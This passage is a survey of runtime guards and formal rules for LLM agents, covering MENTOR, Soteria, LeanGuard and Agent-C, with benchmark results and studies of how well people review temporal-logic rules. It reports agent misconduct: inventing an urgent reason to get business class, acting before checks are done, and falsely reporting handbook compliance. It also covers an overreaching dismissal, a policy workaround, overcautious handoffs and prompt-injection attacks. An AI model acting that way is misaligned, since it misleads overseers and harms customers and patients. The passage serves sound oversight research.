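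*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) comes closest to measuring safe success for a stronger model. As controls were added around a Claude Sonnet agent, the share of tasks completed both safely and usefully rose from 21.8% to 63.0%, while the share completed, safely or not, fell from 75.1% to 66.2%. Several of these controls hid protected data instead of refusing the tool call, which leaves the agent something to work with.

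Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, replayed recorded tool calls under increasingly strict sets of rules. The strictest set prevented 68% of violations, but task success fell from 36% to 7%. A replay is weak evidence about how a live agent would adapt to being blocked.

### When a block saves the task

Blocking can also raise the success rate, because a forbidden change often leaves the database wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that in 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on τ²-bench airline tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The airline tools run any correctly formatted call, even one that the policy forbids.

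The team added four gates, short pieces of code that read the database before a change and reject the change if it breaks a particular rule. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. For the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team did not repeat that test.

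In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, but in at most 1 in 16 without them. The gates helped because the cancellation gate checks the booking record, not the customer's account of it.

In an audit of the blocked calls, the cancellation gate was correct all 161 times, while a baggage gate was correct in only 2 of 42. The gates did not help on retail tasks, where the tools already block many forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

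Their results don't directly contradict those of Sah and colleagues. They measured whether the final database was correct, not safe success, so an agent that produced a correct database could still have skipped a check that no gate covered.

### Right results without the required check

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for those skipped checks. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. The result is correct if the customer is telling the truth, but the agent didn't know whether they were.

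The method analyzes finished runs. For every call that changed data, software replays the ToolGuard code for that call. Whenever the code needs a fact from the database, the software searches the earlier part of the trace for a lookup that returned it. If there is no such lookup and the final database is correct, the run counts as a near miss.

Six models each completed 50 airline tasks four times. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed data, and 4% to 8.5% of all runs. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate. An author labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the chosen version of the detector matched those labels perfectly. In a version written by a different model, only 35% to 41% of detections were correct.

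Agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight had the status "available". They could do this with a status tool that the researchers had added, or by searching for direct flights on the route. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which introduces a guard that guides the agent through the workflow, counts individual changes instead of runs. Without a guard, 25.4% of changes in successful airline runs and 47.6% in retail lacked a required lookup.

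A guard can make some skipped checks harmless. ToolGuard looks up the booking itself before it allows a cancellation, so it would catch a false booking date even if the agent never checked. An evaluation that scores only the agent's lookups would still record the check as skipped.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

More recent models have the same weakness. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases that includes customer service and healthcare operations. For each action, the designers list the facts the agent must establish first, and software checks whether the trace contains each fact, for the right person or item, before the action. If an agent must confirm that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it, reading the record of a different charge doesn't count, even when the amounts match.

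The team ran five models, each in two software set-ups, three times per case. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 67.2%, and GLM-5.2 lowest, at 37.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.4%.

The agents' main difficulty was finishing the investigation before acting. In tasks that called for a single action, they acted before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted at all. When they waited for the evidence, they acted correctly in 93% to 100% of cases in nine of the ten set-ups. Most agents also judged proposed actions well when they only had to allow, block or defer them.

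In another experiment on three of the models, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. The agents acted less often than before, but still acted in about half of the runs.

An agent's own account of its work doesn't reveal these gaps. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of office tasks governed by a company handbook, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook. In one task, GPT-5.5 should have put an employee's dismissal on hold and referred it to someone else, but in every attempt the researchers examined, it revoked the employee's access and announced the departure to colleagues.

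### Fixing the order of steps in software

If agents so often act too early, a company can take the order of steps out of their hands. A workflow engine is conventional software that runs steps in a sequence set by its developers. A cancellation might work like this:

1. The customer logs in, and the engine records who they are.
2. The model works out from the conversation which booking the customer means.
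3. The engine reads that booking and applies the cancellation rules.
4. The engine shows the customer the terms and asks for confirmation.
5. The engine cancels the booking.

The model cannot skip the eligibility check or invent a customer here, because it controls neither. It can still pick the wrong booking, which is one reason for the confirmation step. Developers can also test the sequence before any customer uses it. Dantas and colleagues cite a tool that checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps for structural faults in under a second, though it works only when someone has specified the whole workflow in advance.

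In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) tested a similar idea on an industrial case of employee onboarding. A model read each of 166 staff profiles and chose from a fixed list of approval levels, while software enforced the minimum level that company policy required. Without that minimum, Qwen2.5 identified the higher risk in the 43 sensitive profiles but sent none of them to a person for the mandatory approval. Llama 3.1 sent all 43, along with others that did not need that approval. With the minimum enforced, neither model missed a mandatory approval.

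This was a proof of concept, not live use. The guarantee covers one decision and holds only if the profile data and the policy are correct. The software identified the 43 cases from the policy alone, so the model contributed nothing to that part of the decision. The model is useful in the cases where the policy leaves room for judgement.

Fixing the order of steps reduces flexibility. A customer may want to cancel one flight, put the credit towards another and add a bag, then change their mind when they hear the price. Developers have to anticipate each such path or send the customer to a member of staff. Pacella and colleagues note that conventional automation works well for stable, structured processes but is limited when inputs vary or a step needs judgement. A fixed order can also do harm if it is wrong, as when a 20-question form delays help in an emergency.

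There is a strong case for a fixed order of steps in refunds, cancellations and identity checks, because the required steps are known and a mistake is hard to reverse. A company could fix the order of only those steps and let an agent handle the rest of the conversation.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy as a whole. Suppose refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, and a customer receives three refunds of $400 for the same order. Each refund passes the check, but together they total $1,200. To catch the breach, the policy engine has to add up the refunds already paid on that order before it allows another.

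## MENTOR and Soteria: turning a written manual into enforced rules

A workflow engine can follow only the paths its developers wrote out in advance. In two research systems, MENTOR (October 2026) and Soteria (November 2026), the agent chooses its own steps and the system checks them against rules from a written manual. When either system blocks an agent, it also suggests what the agent could do next, because agents often fail to recover from a refusal alone.

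In both systems, a language model drafts the rules, a process called autoformalisation. A mistake in the draft matters because the software enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

### How MENTOR translates a manual

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, illustrate their system with a short manual for booking business trips. It has three rules:

- **P1.** Check the distance before any booking.
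- **P2.** Do not book a flight for a journey under 500 km.
- **P3.** Book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and there is no economy seat.

Three agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 in the experiments, share the translation:

1. The translator reads the manual and the list of tools, and writes the rules as formulas.
2. The evaluator reads the manual, invents test traces and labels each one compliant or non-compliant.
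3. Ordinary software applies the formulas to the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator corrects its formulas or contests a label, which the evaluator then reviews.
5. The orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements by referring to the manual.

The loop ends when the formulas and the labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

This process can catch a formula that allows a booking with no distance check. It is less likely to catch a misreading that the translator and the evaluator share. If both took "under 500 km" to mean the round trip, they would agree on every trace even though the formula was wrong. Anand and colleagues write that agreement is some evidence that the formulas are consistent with the manual, but does not prove that they capture every requirement correctly. A clinic could strengthen the test by having clinicians label the traces.

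P1 becomes a formula of the same kind as R1 in the example triage procedure, where x is the origin and y the destination:

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

MENTOR applies the formula separately to each route, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The same technique would fix the version of R1 that let one patient's allergy reading cover two patients.

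P3 depends on the travel class, which is an argument of the call. MENTOR writes such rules as conditions on the arguments and passes them to Z3, a program that tests whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions. Z3 can also supply values that satisfy them, so MENTOR can suggest a corrected call.

Neither P1 nor P3 requires the agent to book anything, so an agent that checked the distance and stopped would comply with both. MENTOR therefore adds the requested booking as a duty:

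F(booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y))

The ending "ok" means that the tool confirmed the booking. A failed attempt does not count.

### A travel booking, step by step

Suppose an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. Before the first tool call, another language model, the labeller, turns the request into a structured record with the two cities, the class and the entry "urgent = false". The run then goes as follows:

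1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes P1 and suggests a distance check with both cities filled in.
2. The agent tries another booking, and MENTOR blocks it for the same reason.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km. The labeller reads the tool's reply and marks it "500 km or more", so P2 does not apply.
4. The agent tries to book a business-class flight. MENTOR blocks the call under P3 and suggests the same flight in economy.
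5. The agent books the economy flight, and the tool confirms it.

MENTOR finds these suggestions by turning the timing formulas into a map of relevant situations, such as "distance checked, nothing booked". The map branches on each call the agent might make and each result the tool might return. Software marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps complete a duty. A safe call that makes no progress still runs, but MENTOR attaches a reminder of the unfinished duties.

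Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool had rejected business class. An invented reason does not work with MENTOR, because P3 relies on the labeller's record of what the employee wrote. AgentSpec, a rule-based guard that offers no alternative, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs on a similar task, and five runs ended with no flight.

### Refusing to let the agent finish

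A guard that only checks each tool call separately cannot enforce R2, the rule that the triage agent must eventually escalate a red flag. MENTOR handles this by treating the end of the run as a tool call named `done`. While a duty is unmet, it rejects `done` and suggests a call that would make progress toward meeting the duty.

With this arrangement, a triage agent that had recorded chest pain could not close the case without escalating it. It could still delay the escalation, because R2 sets no deadline. If the labeller misses a red flag, no duty opens and MENTOR lets the agent finish without escalating.

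On one of the benchmarks, MENTOR also stopped refusing `done` after 25 tool calls out of the agent's budget of 40, regardless of what remained open. Some limit is necessary because an agent might otherwise never stop, but a clinic would need to pass the case to a person when the limit is reached.

### Agents that ignore advice

Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, had to treat a simulated patient with low magnesium by checking which foods were in stock and giving a suitable one. It tried to hand over milk without checking. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested the stock check, but the agent repeated the blocked call and tried others until the run ended with the patient untreated.

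MENTOR has a second method for such models, which works only if the operator can change the probability of each token as the model writes. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that can lead only to forbidden calls, and raises it for tokens that continue a suggested call:

p′ = (p + 0.5b) / total

Here p is the model's own probability for the token, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The counter b starts at 1 and rises at each step where the agent does not make the suggested call. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance to the token that begins the stock check, and no tokens are forbidden. Adding 0.5 gives 0.6 out of a total of 1.5, or 40%. If the agent ignores the suggestion once, b becomes 2 and the chance rises to 55%. With this method, Llama checked the stock, found cheese and treated the patient.

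### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. This test suits repeated work, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs would complete all five only 59% of the time if the runs are independent.

The table shows results with written advice on two benchmarks, AgentOrca and MANTRA. AgentOrca tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures. MANTRA comes from the same four researchers as MENTOR and adapts its airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench.

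| Tasks | Model | No guard | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrca healthcare | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 85% |
| AgentOrca healthcare | Qwen3 8B | 23% | 92% |
| AgentOrca healthcare | Gemma 4 E4B | 15% | 82% |
| AgentOrca healthcare | Qwen3.6 27B | 87% | 92% |
| MANTRA airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| MANTRA airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 64% |
| MANTRA retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
| MANTRA retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |

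The healthcare gains are very large for the three weaker models. For Qwen3.6 27B, which already did well, the five-point gain is within the margin of error. There were only 39 healthcare tasks, and even the best models failed at least one run on about three of them. Both models in the table still failed at least once on most retail tasks.

The MANTRA gains are less certain than the table suggests, because the paper gives two different sets of results for runs without a guard. Qwen3, for example, completed 45% of the IT operations tasks in all five runs according to one set and 28% according to the other.

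MENTOR sometimes made an agent's success more consistent without raising its success rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67% of its airline runs both with and without the guard, but with the guard its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks, and the share of tasks it completed at least once in five attempts fell from 75% to 70%. One possible cause is a wrong rule, which would block the right action on every attempt.

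Mistakes by the labeller can also make the guard worse than none. On Sneaky Sasquatch, the set of tasks that includes the magnesium patient, Qwen3 completed 80% of tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 was the labeller, but only 2% when Llama 3.1 was. With no guard, Qwen3 completed at least 33% in all five runs. Anand and colleagues raised the three-run figure from 2% to 68% by training a small model on GPT-4.1's labels.

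MENTOR checks only tool calls. Anand and colleagues state that MENTOR cannot ensure that an agent's messages are correct and does not apply when the agent must interact with people. A triage agent that questions patients would need more than MENTOR provides.

### The scoring error in SOP-Bench

The team also tested MENTOR on SOP-Bench, a benchmark based on industrial procedures, and found a fault in the benchmark's scoring. In the patient-intake tasks, an agent has to look up details, such as whether the patient's insurance is valid, and pass the results to a registration tool. The benchmark's version ignores what the agent enters and returns the correct stored answer for the patient. The scorer reads only the tools' outputs.

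An agent could therefore register a patient with the wrong insurance status and still get full marks. Without a guard, 68% of Qwen3's "successful" intake runs and 48% of Llama 3.1's included a registration that did not match the lookups. With MENTOR's advice, none did, because one of MENTOR's rules blocks such a registration.

Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results for this reason. The error shows that a benchmark's scorer needs validating as much as a guard's rules do. Comparing the registration call's arguments with the earlier lookups was enough to expose the error.

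### How Soteria rejects a plan

MENTOR waits for the agent to propose a call. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the agent write a complete plan first and check it before any tool runs. In their example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation, and the agent writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If it was 24 hours or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

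The airline's policy also requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. Soteria has this rule as a formula:

∀c: cancel. ∃f: no_flown. f ≺ c ∧ f.reservation = c.reservation ∧ f.result = true

Before (≺) every cancellation c, a flown-flight check f on the same reservation must have returned "true", meaning no flight had been flown. The plan contains no such check.

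Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, finds the fault by following every path through the plan and logging the calls on each. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log has no flown-flight check, so the formula fails. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the broken rule to the agent. The agent then adds the check after the lookup and resubmits the plan, with up to eight retries allowed.

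Dafny also checks that every tool would receive valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the conditions in step 3 were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have no next step, and Soteria would reject the plan.

Checking the plan in advance helps most when an early tool call is hard to undo. In the earlier example, a guard blocks the new booking after the agent has cancelled the old flight. Soteria could find the missing identity check while the passenger still has a seat.

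### What happens during the run

Once the plan passes, the agent receives it as a list of remaining steps that shrinks as results arrive. The agent may depart from the plan, for instance to look up another reservation if the customer asks about it. A monitor checks every call against the formulas and blocks any that would break one. After a block, the agent uses the plan to find another way to proceed. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan, which would block the extra lookup.

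Verified plans alone did not stop agents from breaking rules. In airline tests with verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini avoided violations in 80% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58%. Adding the monitor raised both figures to 100%. It also raised the share of tasks completed correctly and without violations, from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some rules require a follow-up action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Soteria checks that each successful path in the plan includes the follow-up, and checks again when the task ends. Under such a rule, a triage plan would have to include escalation on every path where a red flag appears.

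### Checking the rules clause by clause

People are more involved in preparing Soteria's rules than MENTOR's. A language model first drafts the formulas and a contract for each tool. The contract lists what must be true before the tool runs and what its result must satisfy. The researchers then inspect and correct the drafts, and write any missing formulas by hand.

Finally, they go through the policy clause by clause to check that every rule about changing data has at least one matching formula, provided software can enforce the rule from the tool calls. The whole process took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas.

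A coverage check is good at finding omissions, because a clause with no formula is easy to see, but it is weaker at finding wrong formulas. A clinic that applied it to the triage procedure would mark R1 as covered even if the formula let one patient's allergy reading count for two patients. The check also leaves out rules that software cannot enforce from tool calls, such as R4's ban on false reassurance.

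Some errors survived the review. He and colleagues report correcting wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing the results. This improved the rules, but it also means the researchers adjusted them after seeing how agents behaved on the test tasks. A company would need to do a similar audit on its own traces and repeat it when the manual changed.

### Soteria's results

The main test used 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, which covers longer jobs such as editing files. Four models attempted each task once. With Soteria, they broke none of the formulas, for a conformance rate of 100%. The highest rate for any other method on any benchmark was 93%.

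The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly with no violation. The comparison column shows the highest share achieved with either no guard or one of three other guards.

| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best other | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best other | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
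| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved most on retail tasks, where too much caution had been its main problem. In one task, without a guard, it made 11 lookups for an exchange that the policy allowed and then transferred the customer to a person. It made the required change in only 57% of the retail tasks that called for one, but did so every time when it had a plan that specified the change.

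An agent can also score high on conformance while doing little useful work. On Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini with AgentSpec reached 93% conformance but completed no task both correctly and without a violation.

Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is uncertain with GPT-5.4-mini. When the team repeated the airline tasks five times with this model, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had three planning retries in this test instead of eight. It still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run of the benchmark.

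Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guard. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What "no violations" means

The monitor blocks calls that would break a formula, and the researchers counted violations with the same formulas, so the design nearly guarantees a conformance rate of 100%. That rate means no trace broke any of the 98 formulas, provided that the tool contracts describe the tools accurately and the tools return true results.

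If the airline's records omit a flight that the customer took yesterday, the flown-flight check returns "true", the agent cancels the reservation and Soteria reports no violation. Soteria stops a run if a result contradicts the tool's contract, for example if a cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, but it cannot detect a false result that satisfies the contract.

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a policy without breaking any formula. In one run with no guard, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the policy lets customers cancel business-class bookings. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. However, their two cancellation formulas would allow it if the agent checked for flown flights and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, because the second lookup would show business class,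 as the formulas require.

### LeanGuard's proof and its limits

LeanGuard (November 2026) provides stronger evidence that its checking software is correct. Its rules are written in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the written policy, as formalized in temporal logic. Soteria and MENTOR have no comparable proof for their runtime checkers.

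LeanGuard allows a call only if four conditions hold: at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement that applies, no prohibition applies, and the software evaluates all these rules without an error. The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule allows amoxicillin if the record does not list a penicillin allergy. If the lookup fails, a program that ignores the failure might find no allergy listed and allow the drug. LeanGuard would treat the failed lookup as an error and block the call.

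The guarantee assumes that the policy is correct, that LeanGuard receives accurate information about the system's state, and that every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard. For the τ²-bench tests, a language model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them by hand, which produced 45 rules for 43 tools. Sankar and colleagues state that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions made during drafting or correction.

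An LLM judge compared the runs with the full written policy to look for problems that the rules missed. It flagged 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and feedback, compared with 9.7% without a guard. An audit found that some flags were the judge's mistakes, such as an objection to roaming on a phone line that was abroad. Others concerned requirements outside the formal policy or false evidence that a customer had confirmed a change. A language model had simulated the confirmation screen, so the evidence of confirmation was not fully reliable.

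The guarantee does not cover harm in an agent's messages. In a separate test with malicious instructions, five kinds of medical attack, including attempts to make the agent ignore allergies, still succeeded in 21% to 37% of cases. An agent can give a patient dangerous advice without calling any tool, so a clinic using R1 would also need to check the agent's messages.

LeanGuard can also search for a corrected version of a blocked call and prove that the policy allows it. In a replay of earlier runs, it found a correction for 88 of 252 calls it had blocked for wrong argument values, usually within a few milliseconds. Agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown.

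### Agent-C and a gap in a published rule

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025), has the model rewrite a forbidden call before it runs. Backtracking partway through a call requires token probabilities that providers of closed models do not fully reveal, so with those models Agent-C requests a whole new call. It keeps trying until it gets a permitted call or reaches a limit.

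Agent-C raised conformance on τ-bench to 100%, from 77.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% with GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in line with the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. As with Soteria, the reliability of these figures depends on the quality of the rules.

For example, the retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The published formula checks whether the refund goes to the original method or to a payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", but not whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* calls this a faithful translation. However, a refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the formula, although the refund tool might still reject it.

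LeanGuard's retail rules cover a similar case. In Sankar and colleagues' example, the agent receives a malicious instruction to charge an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange.

The four systems leave different work for people to do.

| System | Source of the rules | Help after a block | Main assumptions |
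|---|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | Models translate the manual and test the result | A permitted call or corrected arguments | The translation and the labels are right |
| Soteria | A model drafts; people correct and check coverage | The remaining steps of the plan | The formulas, tool contracts and tool results are right |
| LeanGuard | A model drafts; people correct | The failed rule and a hint | The policy and system state are right, and no call bypasses the guard |
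| Agent-C | Developers write rules, or a model translates the policy | The model writes a different call | The rules and the state that tools report are right |

### How accurate automatic translation is

In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. They cite a finding that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one planning benchmark had the right meaning. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without special training for the task, and the higher is for the best model with such training.

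*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that predates the survey, tested whether models could turn a description of a task into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which is used to specify the starting situation and the goal so that a planning program can find the steps. The tasks came from three simple domains, such as stacking blocks.

GPT-4o's output followed the rules of the language in 96.1% of cases, and a planner could solve 94.4% of the problems the model wrote. The gap between those figures and 24.8% matters most for assurance, because checking that a translation runs, or that a plan satisfies it, does not reveal whether the translation matches the request. If someone asks for a tower of three blocks and the translation specifies two, a planner will find a valid plan for a two-block tower.

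Zuo and colleagues checked the meaning of each translation by comparing it with a correct one. Their software turned both into graphs of objects and facts, added any facts that had to be true once the goal was reached, and tested whether the graphs matched. The method accepts different wordings of the same problem, but it needs a correct translation, which a clinic translating its own procedure for the first time would not have.

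The 24.8% figure does not apply directly to MENTOR or Soteria. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, it had one attempt with no feedback, and its task was to describe block towers rather than write rules about the order of actions. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% across open-ended tasks.

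In a more recent experiment, Anand and colleagues changed the model that translates the manual. On the IT operations tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5, 68% with rules from GPT-5.5, and 34% with rules from Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8. On retail tasks, rules from Claude Sonnet did about as well as those from Claude Opus 5. The experiment measured completed tasks and did not count correct formulas, but it suggests that operators who change the translating model should review and test the rules again.

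## Whether experts can tell a correct formal rule from a wrong one

When a language model turns a written procedure into formal rules, someone has to confirm that the rules are right. Elkoussy and Perez assign this job to domain experts, and Soteria's developers reviewed their rules clause by clause. In experiments, however, people missed many of the wrong rules.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

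Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) tested reviewers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with rules written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that handles measured quantities and time limits. The rules were for a simple game in which blue players on a grid must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move.

Participants saw a starting map and a set of rules that limited the blue players' movements. They then chose one of three answers:

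- The rules are valid, because blue wins on every route they allow.
- The rules are invalid, because no route can satisfy them.
- The rules are invalid, because they allow a route on which blue loses.

The 62 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, but 13 were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants earned extra money for each correct answer.

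Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time could expect to get 15 right, more than the average participant.

Participants also tended to approve rules, both valid ones and ones that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking once they had found one winning route. A reviewer of triage rules could similarly approve a rule after checking only that it permits what a well-behaved agent would do.

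Participants more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28). Confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right. Participants were less than a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right, and the 13 who knew formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

Most participants preferred the English text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats or with the length of the rules, which ran from 17 to 49 symbols. A study of this size could have missed modest effects of format or length.

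### What carries over to a clinician reviewing triage rules

The 45% figure does not predict how well a clinician would do, and Siu and colleagues do not use it that way. Their participants were new to the game, had little at stake and had to trace routes across a map. A triage nurse knows the procedure, has probably seen it go wrong, and would be held responsible for a mistake. R1, the rule that the agent reads a patient's allergies and medicines before it recommends a drug, is also shorter than any rule in the experiment.

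A clinician reviewing a triage rule, like someone reviewing a rule for the game, has to consider everything the rule permits, including runs that nobody has thought of. The tendency to approve rules may also carry over to triage, because Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalysed another team's data from people trained in LTL. The clinician's task is harder in one respect, because safe triage lacks the exact definition that winning had in the game.

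In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make reviewers think harder. Fifty-five people each judged ten cases as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Some had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". This roughly doubled the time they spent, but their accuracy was 66% to 67%, compared with 62% for people who drew nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

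Drawing routes could even support a wrong answer, because three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. When the rules were invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. A clinic that tests a rule only on sensible runs has the same problem, so it needs examples chosen to make the rule fail. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that software could find such edge cases and that lawyers or compliance officers might be better reviewers because they look for loopholes at work.

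### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Some errors come from the notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of how students and 29 researchers understood LTL. The project began after a roboticist's talk introduced LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The researchers got 15% of the English translations wrong and the students 23% to 24%. Both groups made more errors when writing formulas, with researchers getting 28% wrong and students 47%. These results give some support to having a model draft the rules and a person read them. However, the reader would have to notice where a rule differs from a hospital's policy, which is harder than putting the rule into words.

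About half of one class, and 9 of 11 students in a later one, misread the strong "until" (U) as the weak form (W). This common mistake would matter for the triage procedure, because someone who made it with R1 would not see that U requires the agent to read the allergies even when it recommends nothing.

The most common writing error was to leave out G, "always". Without it, R2 becomes:

red_flag → F escalate

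This formula applies only to the first position in the trace. If the patient mentions chest pain in answer to the agent's third question, the agent can ignore it and still pass.

Writing rules with ready-made phrases avoids some of these errors. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 computing students wrote compliance rules in three notations. Rules built from phrases like "a precedes b" and "a leads-to b" were more often correct overall than rules in LTL or in a language for monitoring streams of events, although the more advanced students did about as well with the event language as with the phrases.

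With these phrases, half of R1 becomes "read_allergies precedes recommend", and R2 becomes "red_flag leads-to escalate". A nurse could read both without training in logic. But the phrase for R1, like the formula, wrongly allows the allergies and the recommendation to concern different patients.

### Knowing the procedure and reading the rule

Reviewing a formal rule requires knowing both what should happen in the clinic or the refunds department and what the formula allows. Few people have both kinds of expertise. The four traces below show where each is needed. Ann and Ben are patients in the same session.

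| Trace | Formula for R1 | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Read Ann's allergies and medicines, find no conflict, recommend ibuprofen to Ann | Allows | Accepts |
| Recommend ibuprofen to Ann, then read Ann's allergies and medicines | Forbids | Rejects |
| Read Ann's allergies and medicines, then recommend amoxicillin to Ben | Allows | Rejects |
| Read Ann's medicines and her allergy to penicillin, then recommend amoxicillin to Ann | Allows | Rejects |

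A clinician can reject the recommendation to Ben without knowing formal logic. A logician can explain that the formula allows it because the proposition *read_allergies* doesn't record whose allergies the agent read, but might never think to ask whether one session could include two patients.

Ann's penicillin allergy shows a different fault, which lies in the hospital's procedure. The formula matches the written rule, but the rule requires the agent just to read the allergies, not to act on them. Only someone who knows the medicine would see that the hospital should change the procedure.

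### Accepting and rejecting example traces

Showing reviewers traces instead of formulas has the best experimental support of the available aids. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that works in this way:

1. A language model, or another method, produces several candidate rules from one English description.
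2. Software finds examples on which the candidates disagree.
3. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it "unsure".
4. The software drops a candidate after two judgements against it.
5. The process continues until one candidate or none is left.

In the LTL test, 50 online workers, who were not assumed to have any training, used PICK on three problems about coloured lights, such as "red is on in exactly one state". They reached the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL produced correct formulas for the same problems 43% and 44% of the time.

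The comparison is not quite fair, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK's candidates always included the correct one. Most of the advantage came from one of the three problems. Even so, people who couldn't read the notation did about as well as people who could.

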